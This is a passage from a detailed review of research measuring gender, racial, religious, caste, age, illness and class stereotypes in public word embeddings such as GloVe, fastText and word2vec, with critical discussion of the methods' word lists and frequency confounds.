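Words for people in general could also show a masculine default. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) compared 30 such words, including "person", "somebody" and "humanity", with 38 words for women and 36 for men. In fastText vectors trained on more than 630 billion words of Common Crawl, the words for people were closer to those for men than to those for women, with an effect size of 0.465.

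The absolute difference is small. According to the supplement to *Based on billions of words on the internet, PEOPLE = MEN*, words for people had an average cosine similarity of 0.16 with words for men and 0.14 with words for women. The gap was larger in a preregistered replication with GloVe, at 0.19 against 0.15. The paper also reports that words for men were closer than words for women to lists of common personality traits and to verbs for what people do.

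Because English speakers have long used "he" and "man" for people of any gender, Bailey and colleagues repeated the test without these words or "she", "woman" and the other matching forms. The effect size did not fall much in fastText, where it was 0.43, and it rose from 0.67 to 0.76 in GloVe.

They also checked word frequency and found no significant difference in frequency rank between their male and female lists. They argued that noisier vectors for rarer words wouldn't push the result in one direction, but the shuffled-text experiments, published later, show that frequency can do that. Removing "he", "she" and similar words also reduces this problem, because the frequency imbalance is greatest among pronouns. In Valentini and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia, "female" is more common than "male", and "girl" more common than "boy". If Common Crawl is similar, frequency probably doesn't explain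 the whole gap.

Bailey and colleagues found that in fastText, words for women were closer to traits stereotypical of women, such as "compassionate", than to those stereotypical of men, such as "brave". Words for men were about equally close to both sets of traits. They concluded that the vectors represent women as a special type of person and men as people in general. WEAT would not reveal this because it measures only the difference between the genders.

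But WEAT's subtraction also removes any closeness that a word has to both genders, and the average cosines for verbs in GloVe, from the same supplement, suggest that this matters here:

| Verbs | Words for men | Words for women |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical of men, such as "kill" and "appoint" | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Stereotypical of women, such as "kiss" and "gossip" | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The verbs in the second row are closer to both genders. This closeness adds to the stereotype about women and cancels the one about men, so equally strong stereotypes could look unequal. The finding that words for people lie closer to men is therefore better supported than the claim that only women are stereotyped in the vectors.

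### Languages with grammatical gender

Every Spanish noun is grammatically masculine or feminine, unlike most English nouns. "Mesa" (table) follows "la" and takes feminine adjectives, as "mujer" (woman) does, so the two appear near many of the same words for purely grammatical reasons. FastText also links words by spelling. "Enfermera" (female nurse), "carretera" (road) and "madera" (wood) all contain the final sequence "era>", so their vectors share a component. A gender score designed for English could easily label the Spanish words for road and table as female.

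Grammatical gender also complicates translating a WEAT. In Spanish, "ciencia" (science) is feminine and "arte" (art) is usually masculine in the singular, which works against the stereotype linking science with men and art with women. A low score in Spanish could therefore mean that the stereotype is weak or that grammatical gender has offset it.

*Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) proposes separate directions for the two kinds of gender in Spanish and French. The direction for meaning comes from word pairs that are male and female by definition, as in English. The direction for grammar comes from linear discriminant analysis, which finds the line that best separates two labelled groups. The study applied both to Spanish fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia and plotted occupations beside nouns for objects, whose positions show the effect of grammar without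 stereotypes. Researchers can then compare how far "enfermero" and "enfermera", the male and female words for a nurse, are from the midpoint for meaning, since grammar alone would not explain unequal distances.

Lewis and Lupyan (2020), in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, used embeddings trained on Wikipedia and on film and television subtitles to measure how strongly different languages associate men with careers and women with family. They compared these scores with IAT results from about 657,000 people in 39 countries. People tended to have stronger implicit associations where the main language also had a stronger association, with a correlation of 0.48 for Wikipedia and 0.50 for subtitles. The confidence intervals were wide, from 0.11 to 0.74 for Wikipedia, and neither set of embeddings reliably predicted people's openly stated stereotypes.

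The associations were also related to how often a language has separate job titles for women and men, such as "waiter" and "waitress". This is different from grammatical gender, since French has grammatical gender but uses one word, "juge", for all judges. Lewis and Lupyan argue that the link with job titles is hard to explain if language only reflects existing attitudes, because the structure of a language changes slowly. The link would make more sense if people also learned stereotypes from language. They acknowledge that their data can't settle this, because a third factor could influence both language and attitudes. The 25 languages also provide fewer than 25 independent cases, because related languages often belong to neighbouring societies with similar customs.

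## Racial, ethnic and religious stereotypes in the public embeddings

Most tests of racial stereotypes in embeddings compare people's names instead of the words for racial groups. "Black" and "white" are often just colours, unlike "she" and "he", which almost always refer to gender. A name such as "Lakisha" or "Brad" nearly always refers to a person, and many American readers would guess that person's race. Names also appear in the text that programs process, such as at the top of a résumé or an email.

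### Names and pleasant words

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran three WEATs on names in the GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens. For the first, they took 50 European American and 50 African American names from the original IAT study. They dropped 18 of the African American names, including Percell, Rashaun, Lashelle and Tashika, because these were too rare in the corpus. They also dropped 18 European American names at random to keep the sets equal.

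The names for the other two tests came from a hiring experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50 percent more likely to get an interview. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used 16 of the 18 names for each group. They left out Tremayne and Latonya because those names were too rare, and dropped two European American names to keep the groups equal in size.

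| Names per group | Pleasant and unpleasant words | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| 32, from the IAT study | 25 of each | 1.41 |
| 16, from the hiring experiment | 25 of each | 1.50 |
| 16, from the hiring experiment | 8 of each | 1.28 |

In all three tests, the European American names were closer to the pleasant words. The 26 people in the IAT study had shown the same preference, with an effect size of 1.17. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the GloVe results, which are between 3.6 and 5.6 times the standard deviation that chance would produce with lists of these lengths. The team also found large, significant effects when they repeated the tests on the Google News vectors.

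The three tests are not independent, since seven of the 16 African American names from the hiring experiment also appear in the first test. The comparison with hiring also assumes that closeness to words like "joy" and "love" can stand in for an invitation to an interview. The names that led to fewer interviews score lower in GloVe, but the test doesn't involve any program that selects applicants. Because WEAT measures only a difference between groups, African American names could be closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones and still score lower than the names they are compared with.

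### What a name carries besides race

A name can also suggest a person's class. *Unequal Representations* (Lepori, 2020) summarises research by the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis, who found that how "Black" a name seems is related to other things it suggests, such as education. Gaddis also found that "Black names" are not a uniform category and that lists of them match real naming habits only loosely. Part of the gap in GloVe could therefore reflect what people write about poorer or less educated Americans of any race.

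Names go in and out of fashion, so they also suggest a person's age, and some have other meanings. "Kenya" is one of the 16 African American names in the hiring tests, but on the web it is usually a country, so its vector must reflect news about elections, droughts and attacks there. One name in 16 can't produce an effect of 1.50 alone, but it shows how easily a list of names can bring in other subjects.

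Name frequency is the most serious complication. Dropping the rarest African American names narrowed the frequency gap between the lists, but deleting European American names at random did not match the remaining names for frequency. Van Loon and colleagues found in regional tweets that rare names tend to be closer to negative words regardless of what people write about them. It is unclear how much of the 1.41 effect size would remain if the names were equally common.

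Name vectors contain information about race. *What's in a Name?* (2019) sorted the names in a collection of biographies into 12 clusters using only their vectors. Six clusters were mostly white and three were mostly non-white, including one made up largely of Asian names. The clusters differed by race even though each vector combined a person's first name and surname.

### Letting an algorithm find the groups

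A WEAT can only find a stereotype that a researcher thought to test. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) wrote a program that chooses both the groups and the words. They ran it on three public files: word2vec Google News, the fastText vectors trained on 600 billion tokens of web text, and a GloVe file trained on web text.

The program starts with first names from US birth records, leaving out those with other common uses, such as "May" and "Virginia". It sorts the names into 12 groups by their vectors, without any information about race, and sorts the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 topics, such as food or crime. Within each topic, it assigns each word to the nearest group of names. It then picks the three words for each group that have the highest score:

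score = (group's average name vector − average of all groups) · (word vector − average of the topic)

Subtracting the averages removes what all names share and what all words on the topic share. A crime word scores highly only if it is closer to this group's names than a typical crime word is.

Picking the highest scores would produce striking lists even from noise, so the team rotated the word vectors at random 10,000 times relative to the name vectors and repeated the selection each time. They kept only associations stronger than the rotated data would usually give. The table shows some of the associations that crowd workers later found most offensive. The percentages describe the people with the names in each group.

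| File | Group of names | Associated words |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 70% Hispanic | "illegal immigrant", "drug trafficking", "deported" |
| word2vec | 32% Black, 95% male | "aggravated robbery", "aggravated assault", "felonious assault" |
| word2vec | 32% Asian, including Muslim and Hindu names | "subcontinent", "tribesmen", "miscreants" |
| fastText | 34% Black, 94% male | a racial slur, an anti-gay slur, "dreads" |
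| fastText | 33% Asian, including Muslim and Hindu names | "jihad", "militants", "caliphate" |
| GloVe | 67% Hispanic | "cartel", "undocumented", "culpable" |

The groups match racial categories only roughly. In word2vec, the group with the highest Black share was 48 percent Black and 47 percent white. The program also grouped Muslim and Hindu names together, although the stereotypes about the two religions differ.

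Regional English probably explains some of the associations, but it doesn't explain the slurs. "Miscreants" sounds hostile to American readers, but newspapers in India and Pakistan routinely use it for suspects. The same group of names was also associated with "lakhs", the Indian word for hundreds of thousands. These associations may reflect where journalists write about people called Kamal or Rohan rather than what the journalists think of them.

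Swinger and colleagues asked American crowd workers to match the words to the groups of names according to society's stereotypes rather than their own beliefs. The workers first had to pass a test of whether they recognised the groups, and only 37 percent did. They chose from about eight groups on average, so guessing would have matched the program about one time in eight. Their most common choice matched it 65 percent of the time.

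| File | Significant associations | Agreement with workers | Rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 235 | 72% | 35% |
| fastText | 160 | 80% | 38% |
| GloVe | 442 | 48% | 24% |

The last two columns cover only the 12 highest-scoring topics in each file. GloVe had the most associations but the lowest agreement, so a count of significant associations is a poor guide to how many recognisable stereotypes a file contains.

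Deleting names from a file would not remove these patterns, just as deleting pronouns would not separate "receptionist" from "softball". In the Google News vectors, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". The team checked 2,713 combinations like this one, and in 99 percent of them the words' associations with each other matched their associations with the names. The figure is high partly because the program had picked the words for their closeness to particular groups of names, but the result still shows that the pattern can persist without the names.

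### Surnames, jobs and a century of books

First names did not produce an Asian American group in any of the three files, perhaps because many Asian Americans give their children common English names. When Swinger and colleagues used surnames instead, a group that was 79 percent Asian appeared in word2vec, along with harmless words such as "noodles" and "dumplings".

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, also relied on surnames. They chose 20 each for white, Hispanic and Asian Americans, the last mostly Chinese. They left out Black Americans because their procedure gave almost the same surnames for Black and white people. In the Google News vectors, these were among the ten occupations closest to each group:

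| Surnames | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Hispanic | housekeeper, mason, janitor, mechanic, cashier, driver |
| Asian | professor, official, secretary, physicist, engineer, accountant |
| White | smith, blacksmith, surveyor, sheriff, administrator, statistician |

The scores were related to each group's actual share of the jobs, more clearly for Hispanic than for Asian Americans. Garg and colleagues connect the Asian list with the "model minority" stereotype of Asian Americans as high achievers. "Official" and "secretary" may be on that list because they are common titles in news about the Chinese government. "Smith" is on the white list because it is also a surname.

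To follow stereotypes through time, the team used nine embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, which other researchers had trained on American texts and Google Books. These are free to download, but they are research files, separate from the standard word2vec and GloVe downloads. For each decade, Garg and colleagues averaged the vectors of a group's surnames and compared distances:

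bias = sum over the words m of ( |m − v₁| − |m − v₂| )

Here v₁ and v₂ are the average vectors for the two groups, and |m − v₁| is the straight-line distance between a word and the first average. If "barbaric" were 1.10 from the Asian average and 1.25 from the white one (invented figures), it would contribute −0.15, meaning it is closer to the Asian surnames. Cosine similarity gives nearly the same results, with correlations mostly above 0.95.

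They checked the measure on gender using census figures. Women's share of an occupation explained 46 percent of the variation in its gender score in the Google News vectors, and the relationship was similar from decade to decade. For a smaller set of occupations, they also had crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically female each job is. When they used both the ratings and women's share of the jobs to predict the scores, only the ratings helped predict them. The vectors therefore seem to reflect stereotypes more closely than employment, at least for these jobs.

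In 1910, the adjectives closest to Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous", "hateful" and "cruel". In 1990, they included "inhibited", "passive", "complacent" and "sensitive". The team correlated each decade's adjective scores with those of every other decade and found breaks in the 1960s, when a new law allowed more Asian immigration, and in the 1980s. Russian surnames showed a sharp break in the 1950s, at the start of the Cold War, while the changes for Hispanic surnames were gradual.

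Schiebinger, a historian, told Stanford News (2018) that such work gives scholars a new level of evidence about how stereotypes evolve. The evidence for ethnic groups is weaker than the adjectives suggest. Garg and colleagues reported that words for outsiders became steadily less associated with Asian surnames, but Vallebueno and colleagues found no significant trend in a similar analysis that included error bars. Few Asian people appear in American books from 1910, so a handful of texts could determine which adjectives rank highest.

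### Islam, Judaism and Christianity

Most of the numerical evidence on religion comes from vectors that researchers trained for a particular study. Garg and colleagues trained GloVe on 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005, in overlapping three-year periods. They measured how close words for Islam and words for Christianity were to words for terrorism. The words for Islam were closer throughout, and their association with terrorism grew after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

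The word lists make this association hard to interpret as a stereotype about believers. The Islam list includes "emir", "sultan", "ayatollah" and "shiite", which newspapers use in reports on governments and wars. The Christianity list contains mainly words for belief and worship, such as "baptism", "gospel" and "salvation". The terrorism list also contains general words for conflict, including "war", "soldier", "revolution" and "strike". Even unprejudiced coverage of a war in Iraq would therefore use words from the Islam and terrorism lists together. The increases after the two attacks are more informative, because the lists stayed the same while the news changed.

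Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, also included Judaism. They trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences by American users of the discussion site Reddit, so their results describe that text and not the popular downloads. To reduce noise, they trained five embeddings and kept only the analogies that all five produced. The examples they print are "jew" is to "greedy" as "muslim" is to "powerless"; "christian" is to "familial" as "muslim" is to "warzone"; and "muslim" is to "uneducated" as "christian" is to "intellectually".

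These are a few pairs selected from a longer list, and analogies are a weak test of bias. The racial examples include "black" with "homeless", but also "black" with "landowner" and "asian" with "laborer", and the last two hardly fit current American stereotypes. The analogy in the paper's title isn't among the selected pairs.

Manzini and colleagues also proposed a score that works for more than two groups, the mean average cosine distance (MAC). It averages 1 minus the cosine between every group word, such as "church", "synagogue" or "mosque", and every word on several lists of stereotypes. A score of 1 means the words are unrelated on average.

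| Category | MAC | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.377 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.108 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.141 |

Each category has its own word lists, so the scores don't show that gender bias is more than twice as strong as the others. MAC also pools all the groups, so it doesn't show which religion has the worst associations. The score could be the same whether "mosque" and "church" were equally close to "violent" or only "mosque" was close to it. The scores are useful for comparing an embedding before and after an attempt to change it.

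There is less evidence about the public files. Swinger and colleagues' program found religious words linked to several groups of names in the Google News vectors. A group of largely Israeli names was linked to "rabbis" and "synagogue", a mostly Hispanic group to "rosary" and "patron saint", and the group with Muslim names to "mosques" but also "fatwa" and "martyrs". Most of these words simply describe the religions. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, a review, describes a study in which Kurdi and colleagues scored 20 social groups, including Muslims and Christians, for competence and warmth in vectors trained on 600 billion tokens of web text. Groups that scored as competent tended to score as warm too. Psychologists had expected no link, or even the opposite, based on surveys of openly stated stereotypes.

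### Caste and languages other than English

Swinger and colleagues remark that a researcher in the United States might never think to test for caste, the hereditary ranking of social groups in India. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) tested for caste and other biases that Malik and colleagues had identified as common in India. Hindi fastText vectors strongly reflected caste prejudice and a link between Muslims and negative adjectives. But most of these biases showed no significant result in English, Bengali, Urdu, Punjabi, Marathi or Telugu, either in fastText or in the contextual model BERT.

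The contrast may be real, since many Muslims speak Urdu and its writers have less reason to describe Muslims as outsiders. It could also come from the data or the word lists. Several of these languages have much less text online than English, which makes their vectors noisier, and a word list that works in Hindi may miss the words that express the stereotype in Telugu.

*BhashaKritika* (2025) provides tests for caste, religion and region in Hindi, but it applied them to text it had generated for training language models, not to a public embedding. Multilingual tests have concentrated on gender. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, for instance, covers published fastText vectors for 82 languages trained on Wikipedia and 75 trained on Common Crawl, but only tests associations with careers, mathematics and science. Words such as "woman" and "career" are easy to translate, but a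 list of African American names has no equivalent in Hindi, and tests for ethnic and religious stereotypes need separate word lists for each country.

### Race combined with gender and class

Stereotypes about Black women differ from the sum of those about Black people and those about women. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality for the way categories such as race and gender combine to produce distinct forms of discrimination. Research on static word vectors has applied this idea in three ways, all using publicly released vectors.

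Lepori tested whether Black women's names in GloVe 6B are less closely associated with words for women than white women's names are, and less closely associated with words for Black people than Black men's names are. Each comparison used ten names from each of two groups and ten words for a concept, such as "woman". Lepori measured how well the similarities among these 30 words fit a pattern in which only the first group of names belongs with the concept, and how well they fit one in which only the second group does. The table gives average fits over 100 random samples.

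| Groups of names | Concept | Fit if the first group belongs | Fit if the second group belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, Black men | female | 0.375 | 0.176 |
| Black women, white women | female | 0.091 | 0.669 |
| Black women, Black men | Black | 0.174 | 0.298 |

GloVe associates Black women's names with being female more than it does Black men's names, but the association is much weaker than for white women's names. This might be partly because the names are rare, since a vector based on few sentences has weaker links to everything. The third result depends on the words used for "Black", most of which are names of countries. Men dominate international news about politics and sport, which could bring men's names closer to those countries.

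Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, looked for stereotypes that apply to women of one ethnic group but not to women or to the ethnic group in general. Their example is "hair weaves", which people associate with African American women. Their method compares the group's names with those of every other group in GloVe 840B and keeps the words whose association with the group is above a threshold. It then removes words also linked to women or to the ethnic group as a whole.

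Guo and Caliskan tested the method on 98 words, using stereotypes that people had listed in an earlier survey. It classified 82 percent of the words correctly for African American women and 83 percent for Mexican American women. For stereotypes specific to the combination of race and gender, the figures were 85 and 65 percent. They compare these figures with chance rates of 6 to 14 percent, but those rates appear to be the share of the 98 words that belonged to each group. If so, a program that assigned no words to the group would be right 86 to 94 percent of the time, which is better than the method did in any of the four tests. The accuracy figures therefore don't demonstrate that the method finds real stereotypes, though it may, since Guo and Caliskan set its thresholds to balance hits against false alarms and not to maximise accuracy.

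Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, sorted 100 personality traits without using names. They checked whether each trait was closer to words for white or Black people and to words for men or women, then counted the traits in each of the four combinations.

| Share of traits | GloVe 840B | GloVe 6B | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 59% | 46% | 40% |
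| White women | 30% | 21% | 24% |
| Black men | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| Black women | 5% | 23% | 21% |

The paper's summary contrasts white men, with 59 percent of the traits, with Black women, with 5 percent. The low figure for Black women comes from only one of the three files. In the other two, they had more traits than Black men. White people had most of the traits in all three, but the word lists may have contributed to that. Charlesworth and colleagues included nationalities in the lists and put "American" among the words for white people because psychologists have found that people tend to equate the two. "American" is also a very common word. The traits linked to white men occur about 14,000 times per billion words on average, and those linked to Black women about 2,600 times. The frequency distortion could produce this pattern by itself.

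The team had checked the method on 143 occupations. The totals for each combination of race and gender were close to employment figures, but the method put only 57 percent of individual occupations in the right combination. The share was 69 percent for occupations in which one group clearly predominates.

They also examined which traits were positive, after rescaling the scores so that every combination had a similar number of traits. In GloVe 840B, 56 percent of the traits for white men were positive, compared with 43 percent for Black men, 50 percent for white women and 48 percent for Black women. Class made a much larger difference:

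| | Rich | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| White | 78% positive | 26% positive |
| Black | 69% positive | 21% positive |

The racial gap in positive traits is fairly small when race words replace names. This fits the suspicion that some of the large effect for names comes from the social class they suggest. But "poor" also means "bad", as in "poor service", which would link poor people to negative traits regardless of what anyone wrote about them.

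## Age, class and other less studied stereotypes

The WEAT study, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), added a test for age between its 2016 draft and its publication in *Science*. The test compared two sets of eight names in GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens. Names like Tiffany, Michelle and Eric were meant to suggest young people, and names like Ethel, Gertrude, Wilbert and Edgar were meant to suggest old people.

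In GloVe, young people's names were closer than old people's names to eight pleasant words, such as "joy" and "laughter" (effect size 1.21, p = 0.01). About 43,000 people who took the matching Implicit Association Test (IAT) online had shown the same preference, with an effect size of 1.42. The GloVe result is 2.3 times the standard deviation expected by chance with lists this short, so it is probably not due to chance, but it is weaker evidence than the same team's results for African American names.

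In the Google News vectors, the age effect disappeared (−0.08, p = 0.57), the only one of the ten WEATs to fail there. Caliskan and colleagues attribute this to the short lists and the rarity of the names. Short lists can't be the whole explanation, because the career test also uses eight names on each side and gave an effect size of 1.89 in the same vectors. Rarity is more plausible, but rare names tend to lie closer to negative words, so the GloVe result is also in doubt if Ethel and Wilbert are rarer than Michelle and Eric in GloVe's training text.

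A name also reflects when someone was born rather than their current age. A girl named Tiffany in 1980 is now in her forties and will still be Tiffany at 80. Most people called Ethel or Gertrude were born long before the web existed, so much of the online text about them probably consists of obituaries, family trees and history. "Edgar" often refers to Edgar Allan Poe, who wrote horror stories. The test therefore mixes age with death and with fashions in names, and its design cannot separate them.

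### Swapping "old" for "young"

Testing the words "old" and "young" directly avoids the problem with names. Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018) did this in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* for 15 sentiment tools, which label text as positive, neutral or negative. Some look words up in a scored list, and others learn from labelled examples.

The team collected 4,151 posts and 64,283 comments from a community of older bloggers who write about ageing. They sampled sentences containing "old" and kept 121 in which it described people or ageing. They then copied each sentence, replacing "old" with "young". For example, they paired "This old guy was 3 or 4 feet from the tide line" with the same sentence using "young guy". Any difference in the label must come from the swapped word.

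Díaz and colleagues report that the "young" sentences were 66 percent more likely to be labelled positive. That number is easy to misread. It is the change in the ratio of positive to neutral labels, and it applies to the baseline group in their statistical model, which consists of word-list tools that their developers had validated on text other than social media. The published coefficients imply these shares for that group:

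| Sentence contains | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "old" | 31% | 41% | 28% |
| "young" | 44% | 35% | 21% |

Positive labels became about 42 percent more common, still a large effect for one word. For tools that learn from labelled text, the model multiplies the 1.66 by 0.59, which gives 0.98, or almost no gap in positive labels. The paper's introduction describes tools validated on social media as especially biased, but in the model their age gap does not differ significantly from that of other tools. When the tools were analysed individually, only four of the 15 gave significantly more positive labels to "young" sentences.

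Few of these tools depend on word vectors, so the 66 percent figure is weak evidence about embeddings. In a second experiment, Díaz and colleagues tested the ten GloVe files that Stanford distributes. For each of the 500 most common English adjectives, they used vector arithmetic to find an "older" and a "younger" version. In one file, "stubborn" minus "young" plus "old" gave "obstinate", while "stubborn" minus "old" plus "young" gave "courageous". The control was the adjective's nearest neighbour, which for "stubborn" was also "obstinate". They put all three versions into sentences such as "The … woman wrote an amazing novel" and ran 135,000 sentences through the 15 tools.

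| Adjective, compared with the control | Ratio of positive to neutral labels | Ratio of negative to neutral labels |
|---|---|---|
| "Older" version | 0.91 times | 1.03 times |
| "Younger" version | 1.09 times | 0.94 times |

The differences are small, although with two million labels they are all statistically significant. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia showed the smallest gap and those trained on Twitter the largest. The embeddings also differ in vector length, so the training text may not be the only reason.

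This experiment also had a problem that the first one avoided. In the first, the team had thrown out sentences about old films and other old things, but a static vector for "old" includes all of those uses. "Young" mostly describes people and animals, so subtracting one vector from the other captures some of the difference between living things and worn-out objects. The less positive adjectives may therefore partly reflect how people write about old cars as well as old people.

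In a third experiment, the team trained their own classifier on more than a million tweets. It gave "young" sentences an average probability of 0.59 of being positive and "old" sentences 0.52. When they removed the 13,781 tweets containing either word and retrained it, the gap shrank from 0.067 to 0.006 and was no longer significant. The design nearly guarantees this result, because the classifier gives each word its own weight and can't learn a weight for a word that isn't in its training data. Removing those tweets might not work for a classifier that takes its input from GloVe, because it would still receive the vector for "old" and any associations that vector contains.

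### Older men and younger women

Age stereotypes can also differ by gender. Guilbeault and colleagues scored 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chief of staff", for how male and how old their associations were. The more male a category's associations were, the older they tended to be. The correlation was 0.87 in GPT-2 Large, a contextual language model, but they report that the pattern also appears in word2vec, GloVe and fastText. US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men, so the pattern doesn't reflect the actual workforce.

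The word lists for the static embeddings leave room for other explanations. The young end of the scale is "child", "teenager" and "adolescent". Nannies and midwives work with children, so their job titles would look young whatever the workers' own ages. The old end is "adult", "senior" and "elder". "Senior" often describes rank, as in "senior official", and an elder can be a church leader. If men hold more high-ranking posts in the text, male categories will look older for that reason too. Guilbeault and colleagues got the same result with longer lists, but these also contain "child", "senior" and "elder", and add "baby" and "infant".

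Negative stereotypes about age also concern young people. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Bias of Adolescents in AI*, examined what static embeddings and generative models learn about teenagers, whom the news media often portray as both dangerous to society and at risk from it. They compared what the models had learned with the views of teenagers in the United States and Nepal. A test that compares names associated with young and old people, such as "Tiffany" and "Ethel", can't detect stereotypes specific to teenagers because it treats youth as a single category.

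### Mental and physical illness

The 2017 WEAT paper also has a test on illness, based on a psychological study of stigma about depression. It compares six words for mental illness ("sad", "hopeless", "gloomy", "tearful", "miserable" and "depressed") with six for physical illness ("sick", "illness", "influenza", "disease", "virus" and "cancer"). It uses two sets of seven attribute words, one for temporary things, such as "fleeting" and "brief", and one for permanent things, such as "chronic" and "forever".

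In GloVe, words for mental illness were closer to words for impermanence, with an effect size of 1.38 and a p-value of 0.01. The effect size in the original study of 135 people was 1.01. Unlike the age result, this association also appeared in the Google News vectors, with an effect size of 1.30.

An association like this could be harmful if it led people to dismiss depression as a passing mood. But five of the six words for mental illness are ordinary words for feelings, which usually do pass. "Chronic disease" and "chronic illness" are also standard medical phrases, which bring the words for physical illness closer to the words for permanence without any stereotype. The test would be more convincing if it used the names of diagnoses, such as "schizophrenia" and "diabetes".

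### Screening with long lists of good and bad words

*Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (Rozado, 2020) is the widest search for neglected stereotypes. Rozado tested seven public files: the Google News vectors, four GloVe files and two fastText files. His main word list, the Harvard General Inquirer, has 3,623 words that people had labelled as positive or negative, whereas the original WEAT used 50 pleasant and unpleasant words.

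For each comparison, Rozado added up the vectors for each group's words and drew a line between the two totals. He then projected all 3,623 words onto the line and calculated the Spearman correlation between their positions and their labels. A correlation of zero means neither group is closer to the positive words. As a check, he confirmed that positive words fell towards "life" on a line from death to life, and towards "health" on a line from disease to health.

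| Groups compared | Closer to negative words | Consistency across the seven files |
|---|---|---|
| Young and old | Old people | Consistent |
| Good-looking and plain | Plain people | Consistent |
| Upper class and working or middle class | Working and middle class | Consistent |
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives | All seven |
| Christians and Muslims | Muslims | Consistent, mild to moderate |
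| Religious and non-religious | Non-religious people | Several files |
| Female and male, including girls and boys | Men and boys | Most files, but not GloVe Twitter |
| Sexual orientation | Neither | Directions differ |

The results don't depend much on which words are used. Rozado repeated the tests with 16 other sentiment lists, and the sizes of the associations had an average correlation of 0.84 between lists. Removing a random quarter of the words that defined each group barely changed the results. However, the 50 WEAT words gave some different results from the longer lists. They showed no overall difference between women and men, and they put religious people, not the non-religious, on the negative side. These discrepancies are a good reason to distrust any result based on those 50 words alone.

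A longer list is more stable, but "negative" can still mean different things. Rozado points out that sentiment lists label both "sufferer" and "uncompassionate" as negative, although the first invites sympathy and the second is an insult. To see which kind he had found, he compared each line with 3,872 pairs of opposites from the WordNet dictionary database. Conservatives were on the same side as "narrowminded", "intolerant" and "uneducated", which are faults of character, and liberals were on the same side as "broad-minded" and "generous". Some of this may come from the word's other meanings, since "liberal" can also mean generous or broad-minded.

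The result for appearance is partly circular because words such as "beautiful" and "handsome" are compliments, so a line towards them is bound to point towards other positive words. The same problem affects the result for wealth, since most people want to be wealthy. Rozado suggests that old age may be linked with negative words because people fear death, rather than because they have contempt for the old. He thinks the link might be absent in cultures that revere their elders, but he can't test this with his seven embedding files, which are all English. He also doesn't report matching the groups' words by frequency, so the frequency distortion may have affected some of his results.

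Rozado concludes that worries about gender bias against women are "perhaps overstated", because words for women are on balance closer to positive words. He notes that "janitor", "beggar" and "murderer" lean male, as "engineer" does. This is a fair objection to treating every male association as a privilege. But a favorable average over thousands of words doesn't remove a particular stereotype. An embedding that links women with "lovely" and "kind" could still lower their résumés' ranking for an engineering job.

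### Poverty

In *Are AI systems biased against the poor?*, Curto, Jojoa Acosta and colleagues (2022) focused on poverty alone. They found bias against the poor in word2vec trained on Google News and GloVe trained on Twitter and Wikipedia, and they say this bias worsens older forms of discrimination. In the Twitter vectors, the bias was stronger for words about behaviour, and blaming poverty on how poor people behave is a different stereotype from associating poverty with misfortune.

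The finding fits the large gap that Charlesworth and colleagues found between rich and poor people, but the double meaning of "poor" makes both results harder to interpret. That double meaning can't explain Rozado's result for the working and middle classes unless "poor" was among the words he used. *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, an article from the Barcelona university IQS about Curto's doctoral thesis, describes the literature on AI bias against the poor as scant.

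### What researchers have looked for

Rozado also searched four databases in April 2019 and found 28 papers on bias in word embeddings. Their abstracts and introductions mentioned gender in 26 (93 percent) and race or ethnicity in 15 (54 percent). Only about 10 percent mentioned biases such as age or religious bias, and none mentioned political views or sexual orientation. He counted mentions, not experiments, so the number that tested for age bias could be even lower.

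Rozado suspects that the liberal politics of most universities led researchers to study some groups and neglect others, but he admits that this wouldn't explain why they overlooked Muslims. A simpler reason is that gender is easy to measure. Gendered pronouns are extremely common and come in matched pairs, and researchers can compare the scores with employment statistics. Age has no pronouns, and its most obvious words, "old" and "young", describe many things besides people. Disability received so little attention that even Rozado's screening has no comparison for it.

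The evidence on age in the public files is limited. The only WEAT for age uses 16 names, and its result disappears when the test is run on the Google News file instead of GloVe. Díaz et al. and Rozado used different methods and both found that words related to old age are closer to negative words than words related to youth are, so the direction is probably right. It is unclear how much of the gap concerns old people rather than old objects, illness or death. For gender, by contrast, researchers have compared scores for dozens of occupations across files, training runs and word lists, and have checked them against workforce data.

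## How much comes from the text and how much from the algorithm

If "nurse" is close to "she" in a published embedding, the link could come from three sources. Most nurses are women, so even a fair description of hospitals would often pair the two words. Writers also choose whom to write about and what to say, so the text can differ from the world it describes. Training may then strengthen or weaken the associations in the text. To separate these influences, researchers have deleted articles from a corpus, compared different corpora, and trained different algorithms on the same text.

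### Tracing a score back to single articles

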